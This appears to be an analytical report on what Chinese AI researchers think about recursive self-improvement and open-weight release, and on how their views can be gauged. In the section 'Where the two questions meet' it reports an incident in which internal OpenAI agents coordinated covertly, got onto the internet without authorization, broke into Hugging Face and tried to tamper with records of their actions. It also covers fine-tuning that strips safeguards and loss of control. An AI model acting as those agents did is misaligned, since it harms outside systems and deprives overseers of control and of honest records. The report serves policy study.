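# What AI researchers in China say about recursive self-improvement and open-weight model release

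## What is being debated, and who are the researchers?

Developers in China publish many of the strongest AI models that anyone can download. According to *Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford University policy brief (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025), 22 models from five Chinese laboratories ranked above the best downloadable American model on Chatbot Arena in December 2025. Users of that leaderboard compare and rate models' answers. The people who build and study such models disagree about how dangerous it would be for AI systems to build their own successors, which is called recursive self-improvement (RSI). They also disagree about whether publishing a strong model is worth the risk that attackers will use it to break into computers.

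In this report, "researchers" means people who work on AI at companies, universities and state-backed laboratories in mainland China. Many of the "Chinese views" on AI that people cite come from executives, officials and outside policy analysts. Their statements are good evidence about corporate strategy or state policy, but weaker evidence about what researchers believe.

### Recursive self-improvement and the intelligence explosion

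In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine able to outdo people at every intellectual task could also design better machines, and that "the intelligence of man would be left far behind". Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that the argument depends on repetition, with one AI system building a second, the second building a third, and so on. The term "self-improvement" is slightly misleading, because Ord counts an AI that builds an entirely new system as well as one that edits its own files. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) likewise allows the process to involve a whole research organization, with AI agents, human staff, automated tests and computers each doing part of the work.

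Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which an AI system helps build a better system, which in turn builds a better one, with less and less human work. People also use the term loosely for two weaker things.

A chatbot that drafts an answer, criticizes the draft and rewrites it is correcting only that answer. The underlying model does not change, and the benefit is gone when the conversation ends. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, cites an influential finding by Huang and colleagues that language models mostly cannot correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and that trying can make the answer worse. Most newer systems therefore check their drafts against an external test, such as whether a program runs.

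Some companies have taken the bigger step of automating part of AI research. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, reports that AI wrote over 80 percent of its approved code in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. It also reports that the share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 to 26 percent between March and August 2026. Both self-reported figures appear in Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, a paper with 22 authors, none of whom lists an institution in China. Such figures do not establish that AI is in a loop of self-improvement. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* argues that AI can take a larger part in research without any sustained process of improvement. For example, a laboratory could hand all its coding to AI and still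 find that each new model is no better at research than the last.

A loop exists when model A helps build model B, B is a better AI researcher than A, and B then builds a model C that A could not have built, or would have built more slowly. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky described a similar criterion in the 2000s. According to *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), his definition requires recursive self-improvement to expand a system's capacity to improve, so a better score on some task is not enough.

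Chen and colleagues use a stricter definition. They reserve "open-ended" RSI for systems that also change the standard by which they judge improvement. If the standard stays fixed and external, such as a test suite or a proof checker, they call it "bounded self-refinement", and they find that nearly all the papers in their survey study that. A company whose models build ever better models against a fixed set of tests is doing RSI by Ord's definition but not by the stricter one, so two researchers may disagree about whether RSI "has started" while agreeing on every fact. Chen and colleagues also concede that work inside the leading companies is visible only through what those companies choose to publish, so the literature may lag behind practice.

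The intelligence explosion is the further hypothesis that progress would speed up sharply as AI systems take over AI research. They would act as a larger and faster research workforce and produce better systems, which would enlarge the workforce again. Years of progress would then take months or less, and AI would soon far surpass human ability.

Whether the loop speeds up or peters out depends on a race. Better systems add research labor, but each further advance tends to need more labor than the one before, because researchers find the easy ideas first. Chan and colleagues express the balance as a number *r*, the returns to research effort, for the case in which AI does all of the research:

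- If *r* < 1, diminishing returns win and AI progress fades over time.
- If *r* = 1, progress continues at a constant rate.
- If *r* > 1, progress accelerates for as long as *r* stays above 1.

Chan and colleagues rely on an analysis by Ho and Whitfill, who looked at three subfields and whose best estimates of *r* ranged from 1.2 to 1.9. If *r* stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress, AI progress would be ten times faster within about a year and a half. But it might be slower than that because experiments need computing power, some tasks may be hard to automate, and a large training run can take three months or more however good the researchers are. Chan and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and sometimes mixed, and the estimates of *r* rest on limited historical data and a simplified model. A researcher can therefore consistently expect RSI and still doubt that an intelligence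 explosion will follow.

As AI does more of the work, people may lose both the chance and the expertise to notice when something goes wrong. This is the main way RSI could lead to loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 independent experts helped to write, uses a narrower definition, in which systems operate outside anyone's control and there is no clear path to regaining it. Based on evidence from before December 2025, the report concluded that AI systems at the time lacked the abilities for this but were improving in relevant areas.

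### What a developer gives away with the weights

A language model consists mostly of numbers called weights. Training adjusts these weights, which set how strongly each of the model's artificial neurons acts on others and so determine how the model responds to an input. Among the larger Chinese models, DeepSeek's R1, from January 2025, has 671 billion weights, and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 has a trillion.

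People can use a closed model only through its developer's service, either in a chat window or from other software. An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download, run and modify. People often call such models "open source", but that term usually means that more is released, including the training code and data, which most developers keep private.

Someone who downloads the weights can run the model on their own machines or on rented ones. No data goes back to the developer, so a hospital or bank can keep its records private, but the developer also can't see whether someone is using the model to commit crimes. Users can also fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further on examples they choose. This is usually harmless and valuable, as when someone adapts a model to a minority language or to medical note-taking.

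Fine-tuning can also remove safeguards. Developers train their models to refuse requests for, say, working malware, and further training on harmful examples can undo the refusals. An attacker can also delete the parts of the code that block harmful uses. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint document of the safety organization Concordia AI and the developer Z.ai, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) cite research in which fine-tuning on benign data accidentally weakened a model's safety training. Running and fine-tuning the largest models takes substantial computing power and expertise, so they expect the risk at the frontier (the most capable models at a given time) to come mainly from well-resourced attackers. Those requirements hinder amateurs more than states or established criminal groups, and one capable group can strip a model's safeguards and pass the altered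 copy on to everyone else.

A developer can do little to undo an open-weight release. Hugging Face and GitHub, the websites from which most people download models, can take the files down, which stops many casual users. Removal doesn't affect copies people have already saved, and Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) note in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that users can share these directly with one another over the developer's objections. The developer also cannot fix a flaw in every copy at once, as the operator of a closed model can, because each downloader decides whether to install the new version. Tse and colleagues call open release "one-directional" because a developer can release a closed model's weights later but cannot take them back afterward.

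To judge how much harm a given release does, most participants in the debate use marginal risk, the harm that a release adds beyond what attackers could already do with other available tools. Kapoor and colleagues built their 2024 paper around this idea, with closed models and older technology such as web search as the baseline. Suppose, with invented numbers, that attackers can already exploit 40 of every 100 known security flaws, and that a new open model raises this to 43. The marginal risk comes from the extra three, even if the model can exploit all 43 unaided.

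Measuring marginal risk is fair to developers but awkward for regulators, because small increases add up. In the same example, ten successive releases that each add three flaws would take attackers from 40 to 70, though no single developer added much. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* raises this problem and also warns that a release's effects are hard to estimate in advance. Kapoor and colleagues looked at seven kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks, and found that most earlier studies had not properly measured marginal risk. They thought it was low for automated searches for software flaws, but they were writing in February 2024 about much weaker models, and they expected the answer to shift as models and defenses changed.

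### Where the two questions meet

Cyber misuse means using a model to find or exploit security flaws, write malware or run attacks without permission. It requires many of the same skills as AI research, because both involve long stretches of reading, writing and testing code. A model that speeds up its developer's experiments is therefore likely to be good at hacking too, even if nobody intended that. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a competition in which an AI agent (a system that carries out many steps on its own) identified 77 percent of the vulnerabilities in real software.

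While such a model stays closed, its developer can watch for attacks and cut off the attackers. Once the weights are released, everyone has both its research ability and its hacking ability. That includes defenders, who can run the model on their own systems to find flaws before attackers do, so the net effect is an empirical question.

An incident in July 2026 at OpenAI, which keeps its strongest models closed, brought together the worries about hacking and control. The company had roughly 1,200 internal agents working on hacking tests in isolation from one another. According to Chan and colleagues, agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without authorization, broke into Hugging Face and tried to tamper with the records of their actions. The incident shows that hacking skill can weaken a developer's control over its own systems, though publishing weights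 played no part in it.

Tse and colleagues leave loss of control off their list of open-weight risks because, they say, there is "no substantial evidence" that open release makes it worse than closed release does. They say they will add it if such evidence appears. But open release could weaken oversight. Chan and colleagues want governments to require reports from companies that automate AI research, and perhaps to place outside auditors inside them. Neither measure would reach a stranger who runs a downloaded model in a rented data center. However, the automated workforce they describe, equivalent to millions of top researchers, needs the computing power of a leading developer, and few downloaders have anything close to that. Open release is directly connected to cyber misuse, but its connection to runaway self-improvement is mostly conjecture for now. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global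 AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats open-weight misuse and the oversight of automated AI development as separate priorities.

Openness may even help with a different danger of an intelligence explosion, the concentration of power in the first company or state to achieve one. Chan and colleagues concede that the spread of capabilities could help preserve checks on power.

### The institutions

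Twelve names recur in the Chinese debate. The models in the table are the best-known examples, and most of these developers have newer ones.

| Institution | Kind | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Company | Hangzhou startup that grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer; develops the R1 and V4 models |
| Alibaba's Qwen team | Company | Part of Alibaba Cloud; its Qwen family became the most downloaded on Hugging Face in September 2025 |
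| Moonshot AI | Company | Startup behind the Kimi models, with Alibaba and Tencent among its investors |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | Company | Tsinghua University offshoot that develops the GLM models |
| MiniMax | Company | One of the six startups that the Chinese press calls AI "tigers", along with Moonshot AI and Z.ai |
| ByteDance | Company | Large technology group behind TikTok and the Doubao models |
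| Tsinghua University | Public university | Beijing university with close ties to the AI industry |
| Peking University | Public university | Beijing university with its own AI research groups |
| Beijing Academy of AI | State-backed laboratory | Non-profit research institute |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | State-backed laboratory | Develops models and also works on risk management |
| Peng Cheng Laboratory | State-backed laboratory | Research institute in Shenzhen |
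| Concordia AI | Research and advocacy group | Social enterprise for AI safety and governance; does not develop frontier models |

The middle column simplifies these institutions' ties to the state. Z.ai is a company, but Meinhardt and colleagues list state entities among its funders. By their account, DeepSeek grew with little or no direct state support. It then took outside money for the first time in 2026. The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time at a $50 billion valuation* puts the sum at more than 50 billion yuan (about $7.4 billion) and reports that no outside investor got voting rights except China's state-backed AI investment fund. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding* puts the sum at nearly $16 billion and also counts powerful state-backed institutions among the investors. The universities operate under state direction. A private company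 is therefore not necessarily independent of the state, though these ties don't mean that a researcher at any of these places repeats an official line.

Concordia AI wrote its open-weight safety framework with Z.ai, a company that publishes open-weight models and has a commercial interest in how people judge them. It accompanies a more general framework that Concordia AI developed with the Shanghai AI Laboratory. The open-weight framework lists its contributors' names and employers but not their job titles, so it is safest to read it as a position of Concordia AI and Z.ai.

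Individuals are even harder to classify. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder and chief executive, told investors that he would put basic research ahead of short-term profit and keep building open models, according to The Decoder. He made that promise as an executive, and DeepSeek's researchers may or may not share his reasons. Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University, senior advisers to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), are clearly researchers. So is Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, but he sat on the report's expert panel as the Chinese government's nominee.

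## How do we find out what researchers in China think?

The direct way to learn what researchers in China think about RSI and open release would be to survey or interview a large number of them. A short search in English found no study that does this. One may well exist, because the search did not cover Chinese-language publications, where such a study would be most likely to appear.

The closest survey is on a different question. The Center for Long-Term AI (CLAI), a Beijing organization that Yi Zeng runs, asked students and scholars in AI-related fields about "strong AI" (强人工智能), a term that covers both superintelligence and artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. Corvino and Li (2024), in *Survey*, report that 76 percent thought strong AI could be achieved, that most respondents ruled it out before 2050, and that around 90 percent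 expected it only after 2120. The last two figures are hard to reconcile, because anyone who expects strong AI only after 2120 has also ruled it out before 2050, and "most" is an odd word for 90 percent or more. It would be safer to check the dates in CLAI's own report before using them. Corvino and Li give no sample size or response rate for the survey.

People who describe Chinese views on RSI and open release therefore rely mostly on speeches, papers, press interviews, signatures and social media posts.

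### Questionnaires

Unlike the other methods, a questionnaire asks everyone the same questions and produces a percentage. But the percentage can be wrong because few people answered. For a random sample of *n* people, of whom a share *p* give a certain answer, the usual 95 percent margin of error is about 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). If 30 researchers answer and half of them are worried about RSI, the margin is about 18 points either way, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 32 to 68 percent. If 1,028 people answer and 80 percent agree with a statement, the margin is about 2.4 points.

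A large sample doesn't help if the people who answer differ from those who don't. In another invented case, 30 percent of 1,000 researchers are worried about RSI. The worried ones care more about the subject, so 20 percent of them reply, compared with 10 percent of the rest. The survey therefore gets 60 worried respondents and 70 others, and reports that 46 percent are worried. With the margin of error, the published range would run from about 38 to 55 percent, which excludes the true figure. Inviting 10,000 researchers would produce 46 percent again, with a narrower margin that made the wrong answer look more certain.

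The bias could also make worry look less common than it is. If worried researchers feared trouble at work and replied at half the rate of their colleagues, the same 30 percent would appear as about 18 percent. Both patterns are plausible in China, and a reader could not tell from the response rate alone which had occurred.

The wording of survey questions matters at least as much. CLAI surveyed people in China and found that 27.4 percent supported a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, and 5.65 percent supported a six-month pause in all research on large models. In the same survey, 90.81 percent said an ethics, safety and governance framework should be mandatory for every large model used in social services. Corvino and Li report these results together, and someone could use them to describe the respondents as either strongly for restraint or strongly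 against it.

### The 2024 survey of students

Corvino and Li's own survey is the best-documented one close to this subject. In April 2024 they asked 510 students at Tsinghua University and 518 at Peking University about the risks of AI. They recruited through each university's Treehole (树洞), an online platform open only to its current students, and paid participants between 3 and 20 yuan ($0.42 to $2.80) each. Participants gave a WeChat ID to receive the money, which stopped people from answering twice. Corvino and Li took much of their wording from American polls, especially one by the research group Rethink Priorities, so that they could compare the answers.

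| Statement or proposal | Agreed (%) | Disagreed (%) | Neutral or unsure (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will do more good than harm for society | 80 | 7.5 | 12.5 |
| The Chinese government should regulate AI | 85.3 | 6.0 | 8.7 |
| AI will be developed safely without US–China cooperation | 25.7 | 60.7 | 13.6 |
| Pause large-scale AI development worldwide for at least six months | 35.2 | 43.3 | 21 |
| AI will one day be more intelligent than humans | 50 | 32.6 | 17.5 |
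| AI could eventually threaten the human race | 17.3 | 63.7 | 19.0 |

The article's opening summary misprints two of these results, giving 31 percent for support for regulation and 7 percent for the belief that safety requires cooperation.

The students' answers about extinction depended on the question. When they ranked possible causes of human extinction, misaligned AI (AI whose goals conflict with what people want) came last, behind nuclear war, natural disaster, climate change and pandemics. But when they ranked the risks of AI itself, existential risk received the second-highest number of first-choice votes, after surveillance and loss of privacy. For the last row of the table, respondents were asked how worried they were, but Corvino and Li present the answers as agreement that AI could pose an extinction-level threat, which someone can believe without being worried.

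We can learn little about researchers from the survey. Students of any subject could take part, and none of the questions covered self-improving AI or open release. Participants volunteered by responding to a forum post, so the 2.4-point margin of error, which is calculated for a random sample, understates the uncertainty. The students also answered nine months before DeepSeek released R1, when they had seen much weaker models than researchers work with now.

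Some evidence suggests that expertise changes the answers, but not in a consistent direction. Tsinghua students, who said they were more familiar with AI, were less likely than Peking University students to think it would surpass human intelligence. CLAI's respondents, who studied or worked in AI-related fields, were more likely than the students to believe in strong AI, but their question was worded differently. So we can't correct the student figures by assuming that researchers are more worried or less worried than students.

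### Confidential interviews and laboratory visits

An interviewer can ask what a respondent means by RSI, which is useful because people define it in several ways. A promise of confidentiality also lets employees disagree with their company's public position. Interviewers elsewhere have asked researchers about this subject, including 25 at institutions such as OpenAI and Stanford in 2025.

For China, the closest equivalent is press interviews. Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us* (2026) reports that for some engineers at top Chinese laboratories "the apocalypse feels like a first-world problem". They say their laboratories trail American ones by months or more, and some regard an existential threat as distant. These interviews are useful because the engineers build models and, being anonymous, have one less reason to flatter an employer. But readers can't tell how many engineers spoke,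 where they work or how the reporter found them. The article then generalizes from "some" engineers to what "those building and regulating" China's leading models think, which the anonymous interviews can't support.

A visitor to a laboratory can see how a team works, what equipment it has and perhaps how much of its code AI now writes. But the hosts decide whom the visitor meets, and an employee with a manager in the room has little reason to discuss private fears. In ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi*, a podcast discussion from July 2026, the staff writer Lily Ottinger mentions touring Chinese AI laboratories. She reports from the trip that a Chinese company is helping Kazakhstan build a national AI program. Hosts are happy to share that sort of commercial fact, but it doesn't show what the researchers there expect from RSI.

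### Speeches and papers

Most claims about named researchers come from their public statements, and the best evidence is usually in Chinese. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, an essay on three senior scientists, discusses how far to trust such statements. Prominent people generally avoid contradicting Communist Party guidelines, and some repeat a message because they are told to. But they have considerable freedom to say what they think on issues where the top leadership has not settled on a position.

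According to the essay, Chinese warnings about AI are probably not propaganda meant to make other countries slow down, although some foreign readers suspect they are. The evidence is that most of the essay's sources are Chinese-language statements on local platforms, many of them speeches to audiences in China that nobody promoted abroad. This is a good argument, but it doesn't rule out domestic motives. The essay itself suggests that some experts talk about safety to join a global class of farsighted technologists, and that this is more likely when their interest is recent and shallow.

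Money is another motive. Zhang Bo of Tsinghua University, one of the three, is also chief scientist of RealAI, a company that sells protection for AI systems. In *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, Qian quotes an interview that Z.ai's chief executive, Zhang Peng, gave just before the company sold shares to the public. She concedes that skeptics could dismiss his remarks as hype, but replies that founders, academics and scientists close to the state all describe a similar route to AGI, which suggests to her more than coordinated messaging. The argument has some force, though people can also describe similar routes because they face the same incentives, and she notes that all of them work under the same shortage of chips.

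We can check what researchers say against what their institutions do. Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, says that safety should advance as fast as capability. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* says his laboratory has one of China's largest and best groups of safety researchers. Huang Tiejun, chairman of the Beijing Academy of AI, has called for investing as much in responding to risks as in development, but his academy has not been a major producer of safety research. Huang may still be sincere, since a chairman may not control the budget, but Zhou's statements are stronger evidence of a priority that his institution has acted on.

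Quotations also need their context. At a conference in 2022, Zhang Bo said that people had "already lost control" of machines whose intelligence was still rudimentary. He was talking about how hard it is to control the behavior of neural networks, and the present dangers he had in mind included fraud using deepfakes. Quoted alone, the phrase sounds like a warning that AI is escaping human authority.

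Most foreign readers see such remarks only after someone has cut and translated them. In January 2026 Tsinghua and Z.ai held a public discussion among leading researchers and founders. A technology influencer published a 40-page Chinese transcript, and ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026) translates about half of it. Sinica Podcast's *In the Second Half of Tencent's AI Journey* (2026) is a translation, by Google's Gemini model, of an interview at a conference about industrial uses of AI, in which a senior Tencent executive questions the company's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu. This was a setting for talking about products, so one shouldn't conclude much from what Yao left out.

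Research papers are more deliberate than speeches. CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve* describes a September 2026 paper by people at ByteDance, Tsinghua, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and other institutions. They set out stages toward genuine RSI and call for strict safeguards. The paper is evidence that identifiable researchers treat RSI as a serious goal and acknowledge its risks. But it gives no timetable, so it can't show how soon they expect RSI, and the co-authors may not all agree with every sentence.

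Searching papers for particular terms can also miss relevant work. Qian argues that two organizations were trying to do RSI by most technical readings, though neither used the term in English or Chinese. In September 2025 the state-backed Shanghai Innovation Institute described a "self-evolving closed loop" (自进化闭环) in which records of an AI agent's work are used to train the model further. It also claimed that its system had discovered over 100 new neural network architectures in two days. In February 2026 MiniMax claimed that AI was generating 80 percent of its newly committed code. Qian doesn't think either organization was hiding anything. Automating research is useful whatever one believes about AGI, so the engineers didn't need the term.

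The vocabulary then changed within months. The September paper has "Recursive Self-Improvement" in its title. *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI* (Li, 2026) reports that by November Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai, was calling RSI a critical route to AGI and warning about human oversight. A count of the phrase in Chinese sources would show a surge of interest in 2026, but some of it would come from people renaming work they were already doing.

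### Signatures and social media posts

A signature shows that someone accepted a fixed text on a particular date. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) notes that Yi Zeng signed both a call to pause giant AI experiments and the Center for AI Safety's Statement on AI Risk. Zeng has also told the UN Security Council that AI could cause human extinction, so his signatures match a view he has explained at length. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that campaigns for international limits on advanced AI, published the document as a collection of encouraging signs, so it is not a representative sample of Chinese opinion.

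A signature on an open letter can become a poor guide to what the signer thinks. Huang Tiejun signed the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4. In 2025 he gave no sign of regretting it, but he argued that the right response to risk was to speed up defenses rather than slow capabilities down. Counting him as a supporter of a pause now would oversimplify his view. We also can't learn from a list of signatures what other researchers think. Those who didn't sign may have disagreed, their employers may have objected, or nobody may have sent them the letter.

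Social media posts are less formal and can be surprisingly frank, and they can show a person's reasoning in more detail than a questionnaire. ChinaTalk's *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* describes a September 2026 post by Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher who writes kernels, the low-level programs that make models run fast on chips. Liu expects AI to write kernels as well as he does within six months to a year. He says he keeps working because other companies would go ahead without him, and he argues that DeepSeek should make the most advanced AI open and cheap for everyone.

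But Liu's post is one person's reasoning, and people heard about it because it went viral. DeepSeek neither endorsed the post nor asked Liu to remove it, so it isn't a company position. According to ChinaTalk, comments on the blog and on the platforms Zhihu and Xiaohongshu were overwhelmingly supportive. Both platforms are popular with China's technology workers, but the commenters may not be AI researchers, and people who disagree with a popular patriotic post may not say so.

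### Political caution

Liu's post contains a visible case of self-censorship. He predicted that AI might lead to a kind of communism and began to describe it, but then broke off, writing that he was "worried this won't clear the censors otherwise". Writers who censor themselves usually don't say so, and readers can't tell what is missing.

The students may have been cautious too. Corvino and Li warn that respondents in an authoritarian system may give the answers they think are expected, and the WeChat IDs made their survey less than fully anonymous. They single out the questions on regulation and on cooperation with the United States as political. On both, most students gave the answer the government prefers. They may have answered out of fear or because they sincerely agreed. American support for regulation was also high in the polls Corvino and Li used for comparison.

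Official positions now make some statements about RSI and open release safer than others. Mint reports that Xi Jinping said in July 2026 that AI should always remain under human control. The hosts of ChinaTalk's podcast at first read his speech at that month's World AI Conference as a strong endorsement of openness. Researchers can therefore safely praise open models or call for human control, whether or not they believe what they are saying. Criticizing open release, or claiming that people will be unable to keep control of AI, is riskier for the speaker and so is better evidence of a private belief. If such statements are rare, though, that may reflect caution as much as lack of concern.

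Survey designers have a partial remedy called a list experiment. Half the respondents see three harmless statements, and the other half see the same three plus a sensitive one, such as "Companies should not publish the weights of their strongest models." Everyone reports only how many statements they agree with, which usually hides their answer to the sensitive one. If the averages were 1.5 and 1.8 (again invented numbers), about 30 percent of respondents would agree with the sensitive statement. The method needs many more respondents than a direct question for the same precision, and China doesn't have many researchers who build frontier models.

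### Selective reporting

Chinese media coverage is a poor guide to what researchers in China have read. In April 2025, American forecasters published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which automated AI research leads to superintelligence during a race between the United States and China. One Chinese article about it appeared on WeChat within a day and then on the news sites Sina Finance and The Paper. It retold the timeline almost month by month, including the point in June 2027 when AI learns to improve itself, but left out everything about China. A user of the video site Bilibili posted part of a long interview with two of the scenario's creators. The excerpt included their debate about an intelligence explosion but not the later discussions of misalignment and the race with China.

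Some personal blogs kept the sensitive parts, and a discussion on Zhihu drew more than 155,000 views, with many commenters objecting to what they saw as anti-China bias. The original website also remained accessible in China without special software, so researchers who read English could see the whole scenario even if the press had left parts out. Outsiders can't tell whether the cuts came from officials, editors or nervous writers, so they are weak evidence of what the state wanted hidden.

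Much English-language reporting has a different problem, because it describes Chinese opinion second-hand. Thompson (2026) based *How China Thinks About AI* on interviews with a dozen experts on China and AI. In *China is scared of AI*, the analyst Kyle Chan (2026) writes that Chinese AI companies believe the takeoff moment, when self-improvement would accelerate beyond human control, is still a long way off. He may well be right, and the engineers who spoke to Mint said similar things, but he is generalizing about companies and doesn't cite a count of researchers.

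These sources are also less independent than they look. Mint quotes Zilan Qian on how researchers in China think, and Qian quotes Zhang Peng in a translation by Kyle Chan. A small group of skilled English-speaking specialists supplies much of what foreign readers know, so three articles that agree may draw on the same few people.

It is also hard to tell whose views official documents express. China's *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, from September 2025, covers risks including the misuse of AI to build chemical or biological weapons. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes it as a statement of how technical experts and policy advisers in China understand AI risks, while Mint attributes the framework's warning about AI competing with humanity for control to the country's top internet regulator. Both descriptions may be accurate, since experts can help write a regulator's document. But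 readers can't tell from the text which sentences a researcher would have written without officials involved.

### Translation

Several important terms have more than one reasonable meaning.

| Chinese term | One meaning | Another meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 通用人工智能 | general-purpose AI | AGI |
| 智能爆发 | intelligence explosion | a looser "intelligence burst" |
| 安全 | safety, such as preventing accidents | security, such as keeping out hackers |
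| 开源 | open source, including training code and data | open weights only |

通用人工智能 is the hardest term to translate. Its first two characters mean "general-purpose" and the other four mean "artificial intelligence", so the term itself doesn't indicate human-level ability. Qian argues that readers could safely take it to mean general-purpose AI when Beijing used it in 2017. China's Five-Year Plan of March 2026 uses it again, but also mentions general-purpose large models (通用大模型) separately. Since the planners evidently meant two different things, she translates 通用人工智能 in the plan as AGI. The separate mention is good evidence that the term's meaning has changed, though it doesn't establish what the planners think AGI would be able to do.

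Two researchers with the same expectations can give different answers when a questionnaire asks when 通用人工智能 (artificial general intelligence) will arrive. One who takes the term to mean a versatile chatbot will answer that it already has, while one who takes it to mean a machine that equals people at everything may answer 2045. The average of their answers would represent neither view. The student survey had a milder version of this problem because Corvino and Li could not translate "transformative AI" literally. They used 前沿人工智能 ("frontier AI"), which sounds less dramatic.

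The ambiguity of 智能爆发 matters more directly for RSI. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that in a 智能爆发, AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) notes that some Chinese readers take the phrase to mean "intelligence burst", which need not involve AI building its own successors. In either reading, the warning is a Party journal's view, which researchers may not share.

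Huxiu's *递归自我改进* ("Recursive self-improvement", 2026), a long Chinese guide to RSI, distinguishes it from 递归式改进 ("recursive improvement"), in which AI repeatedly improves another system, such as a piece of software, without getting better at making improvements. A hurried translator could easily use the same English phrase for both and turn a remark about ordinary automation into a prediction of RSI. A questionnaire could avoid the problem by leaving out the labels and asking, for example, when an AI system will be able to design and train a better successor without human help.

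## How do researchers in China expect AI to improve itself?

Qian, an analyst at the Oxford China Policy Lab, argues that scientists in China tend to expect AI to improve itself more slowly than in most American accounts. She says they think AI will reach human-level intelligence by acting in the physical world and learning from what happens. Researchers call this embodied AI, and it usually requires a robot. In most American accounts, AI instead improves itself by writing code. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, is aiming for AI in 2028 that can build its own successor without people.

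### The loop through the physical world

Qian takes the process from an interview with Zhang Peng, Z.ai's chief executive, then looks for each part of it in statements by other people in China. A hypothetical robot that clears tables can show how the process works.

The robot first needs a multimodal model, which handles images, sound and language together, so that it can see a glass, hear it scrape across the table and understand a request to move it. Yan Junjie, the chief executive of MiniMax, says AGI is inherently multimodal.

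Before moving, the robot uses a world model to predict how its actions will change the scene. It searches among possible states of the table, much as a language model searches among possible chains of words when reasoning about a problem. It can work out, for example, that the glass will probably tip if pushed near the rim. The Beijing Academy of AI predicted that world models would become the main path to AGI in 2026.

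When the robot then pushes the glass, the result may differ from the forecast because the table is wet or the glass is heavier than it looks. Wang Zhongyuan, the academy's director, considers this kind of interaction with people and objects the key ability for AGI.

The model then trains on the result. Zhang Peng says the system will "learn again, and modify my model", after which the changed robot tries again and gathers new experience. Wu Yongming, Alibaba's chief executive, thinks AI can't complete the self-improvement loop without this step, because existing text and images contain only what people have already expressed. He expects that once AI works in enough physical settings, it will build its own training infrastructure, improve its supply of data and redesign its own architecture.

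The people Qian cites accept different parts of this picture.

| Person | Role | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang Bo | Researcher, Tsinghua University | AI moves from talking with people, to acting in virtual worlds, to acting in the physical one |
| Andrew Yao | Researcher, Tsinghua University | AI needs embodiment to understand the physical world, but large models remain the foundation |
| Zhou Bowen | Director, Shanghai AI Laboratory | Physical interaction belongs to the final stage of AGI development |
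| Zhu Song-chun | Dean, Beijing Institute for General AI | Emotion and language are the true marks of human intelligence; his institute wants robots to acquire values from human examples |
| Ya-Qin Zhang | Researcher, Tsinghua University | A biological stage follows embodied AI |
| Zhang Peng | Chief executive, Z.ai | Describes the whole loop, though his company puts coding agents first |
| Wu Yongming | Chief executive, Alibaba | AI must learn from physical settings to surpass its training |
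| Liang Wenfeng | Founder, DeepSeek | Bets on mathematics and code, multimodality and natural language, with no clear interest in robots |

The five researchers at the top of the table are mainly claiming that AI can't fully understand the world without a body. They can believe this without expecting AI to improve itself, because a robot could learn a great deal through its body while engineers did all the work of improving it. Zhang Peng and Wu Yongming, who do describe the complete self-improvement loop, both run companies that sell AI.

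Two other examples come closer to supporting Qian's claim. Zheng Nanning, a professor at Xi'an Jiaotong University who briefed China's Politburo on AI in April 2025, described a self-improving system at a conference that July. It would split a broad objective into tasks, act, and use the results to keep refining its own behavior. Researchers at Tsinghua have proposed "self-evolving embodied AI", which would update its memory, goals, physical abilities and underlying model from experience. According to *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), a review of the field, the Tsinghua framework also covers changes to how the system trains and evaluates itself. Overall, there is good evidence that prominent researchers in China think AGI needs a body, but weaker evidence that they expect AI to improve itself through one.

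### When learning from experience becomes recursive

A robot that retrains on its mistakes is not yet doing RSI if engineers wrote the rule for choosing which mistakes to train on and that rule never changes. It may get better at clearing tables, but it doesn't get better at learning. *Who Improves the Robot?* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) makes this distinction precise. The paper is only partly a Chinese view, since its lead authors are at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and their co-authors work at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, Xiaomi and several American companies and universities.

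They describe a robot after *k* rounds of improvement by four things:

- Θₖ, the weights of its trained models
- Hₖ, the "harness" around the models, such as prompts, memory, tools and control code
- Φₖ, the improvement procedure, which proposes changes, trains the models and decides what to keep
- Dₖ, the stored record of its experience

In the next round the robot works, adds to its experience, and applies the procedure:

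(Θₖ₊₁, Hₖ₊₁, Φₖ₊₁) = Φₖ(Θₖ, Hₖ, Φₖ; Dₖ₊₁)

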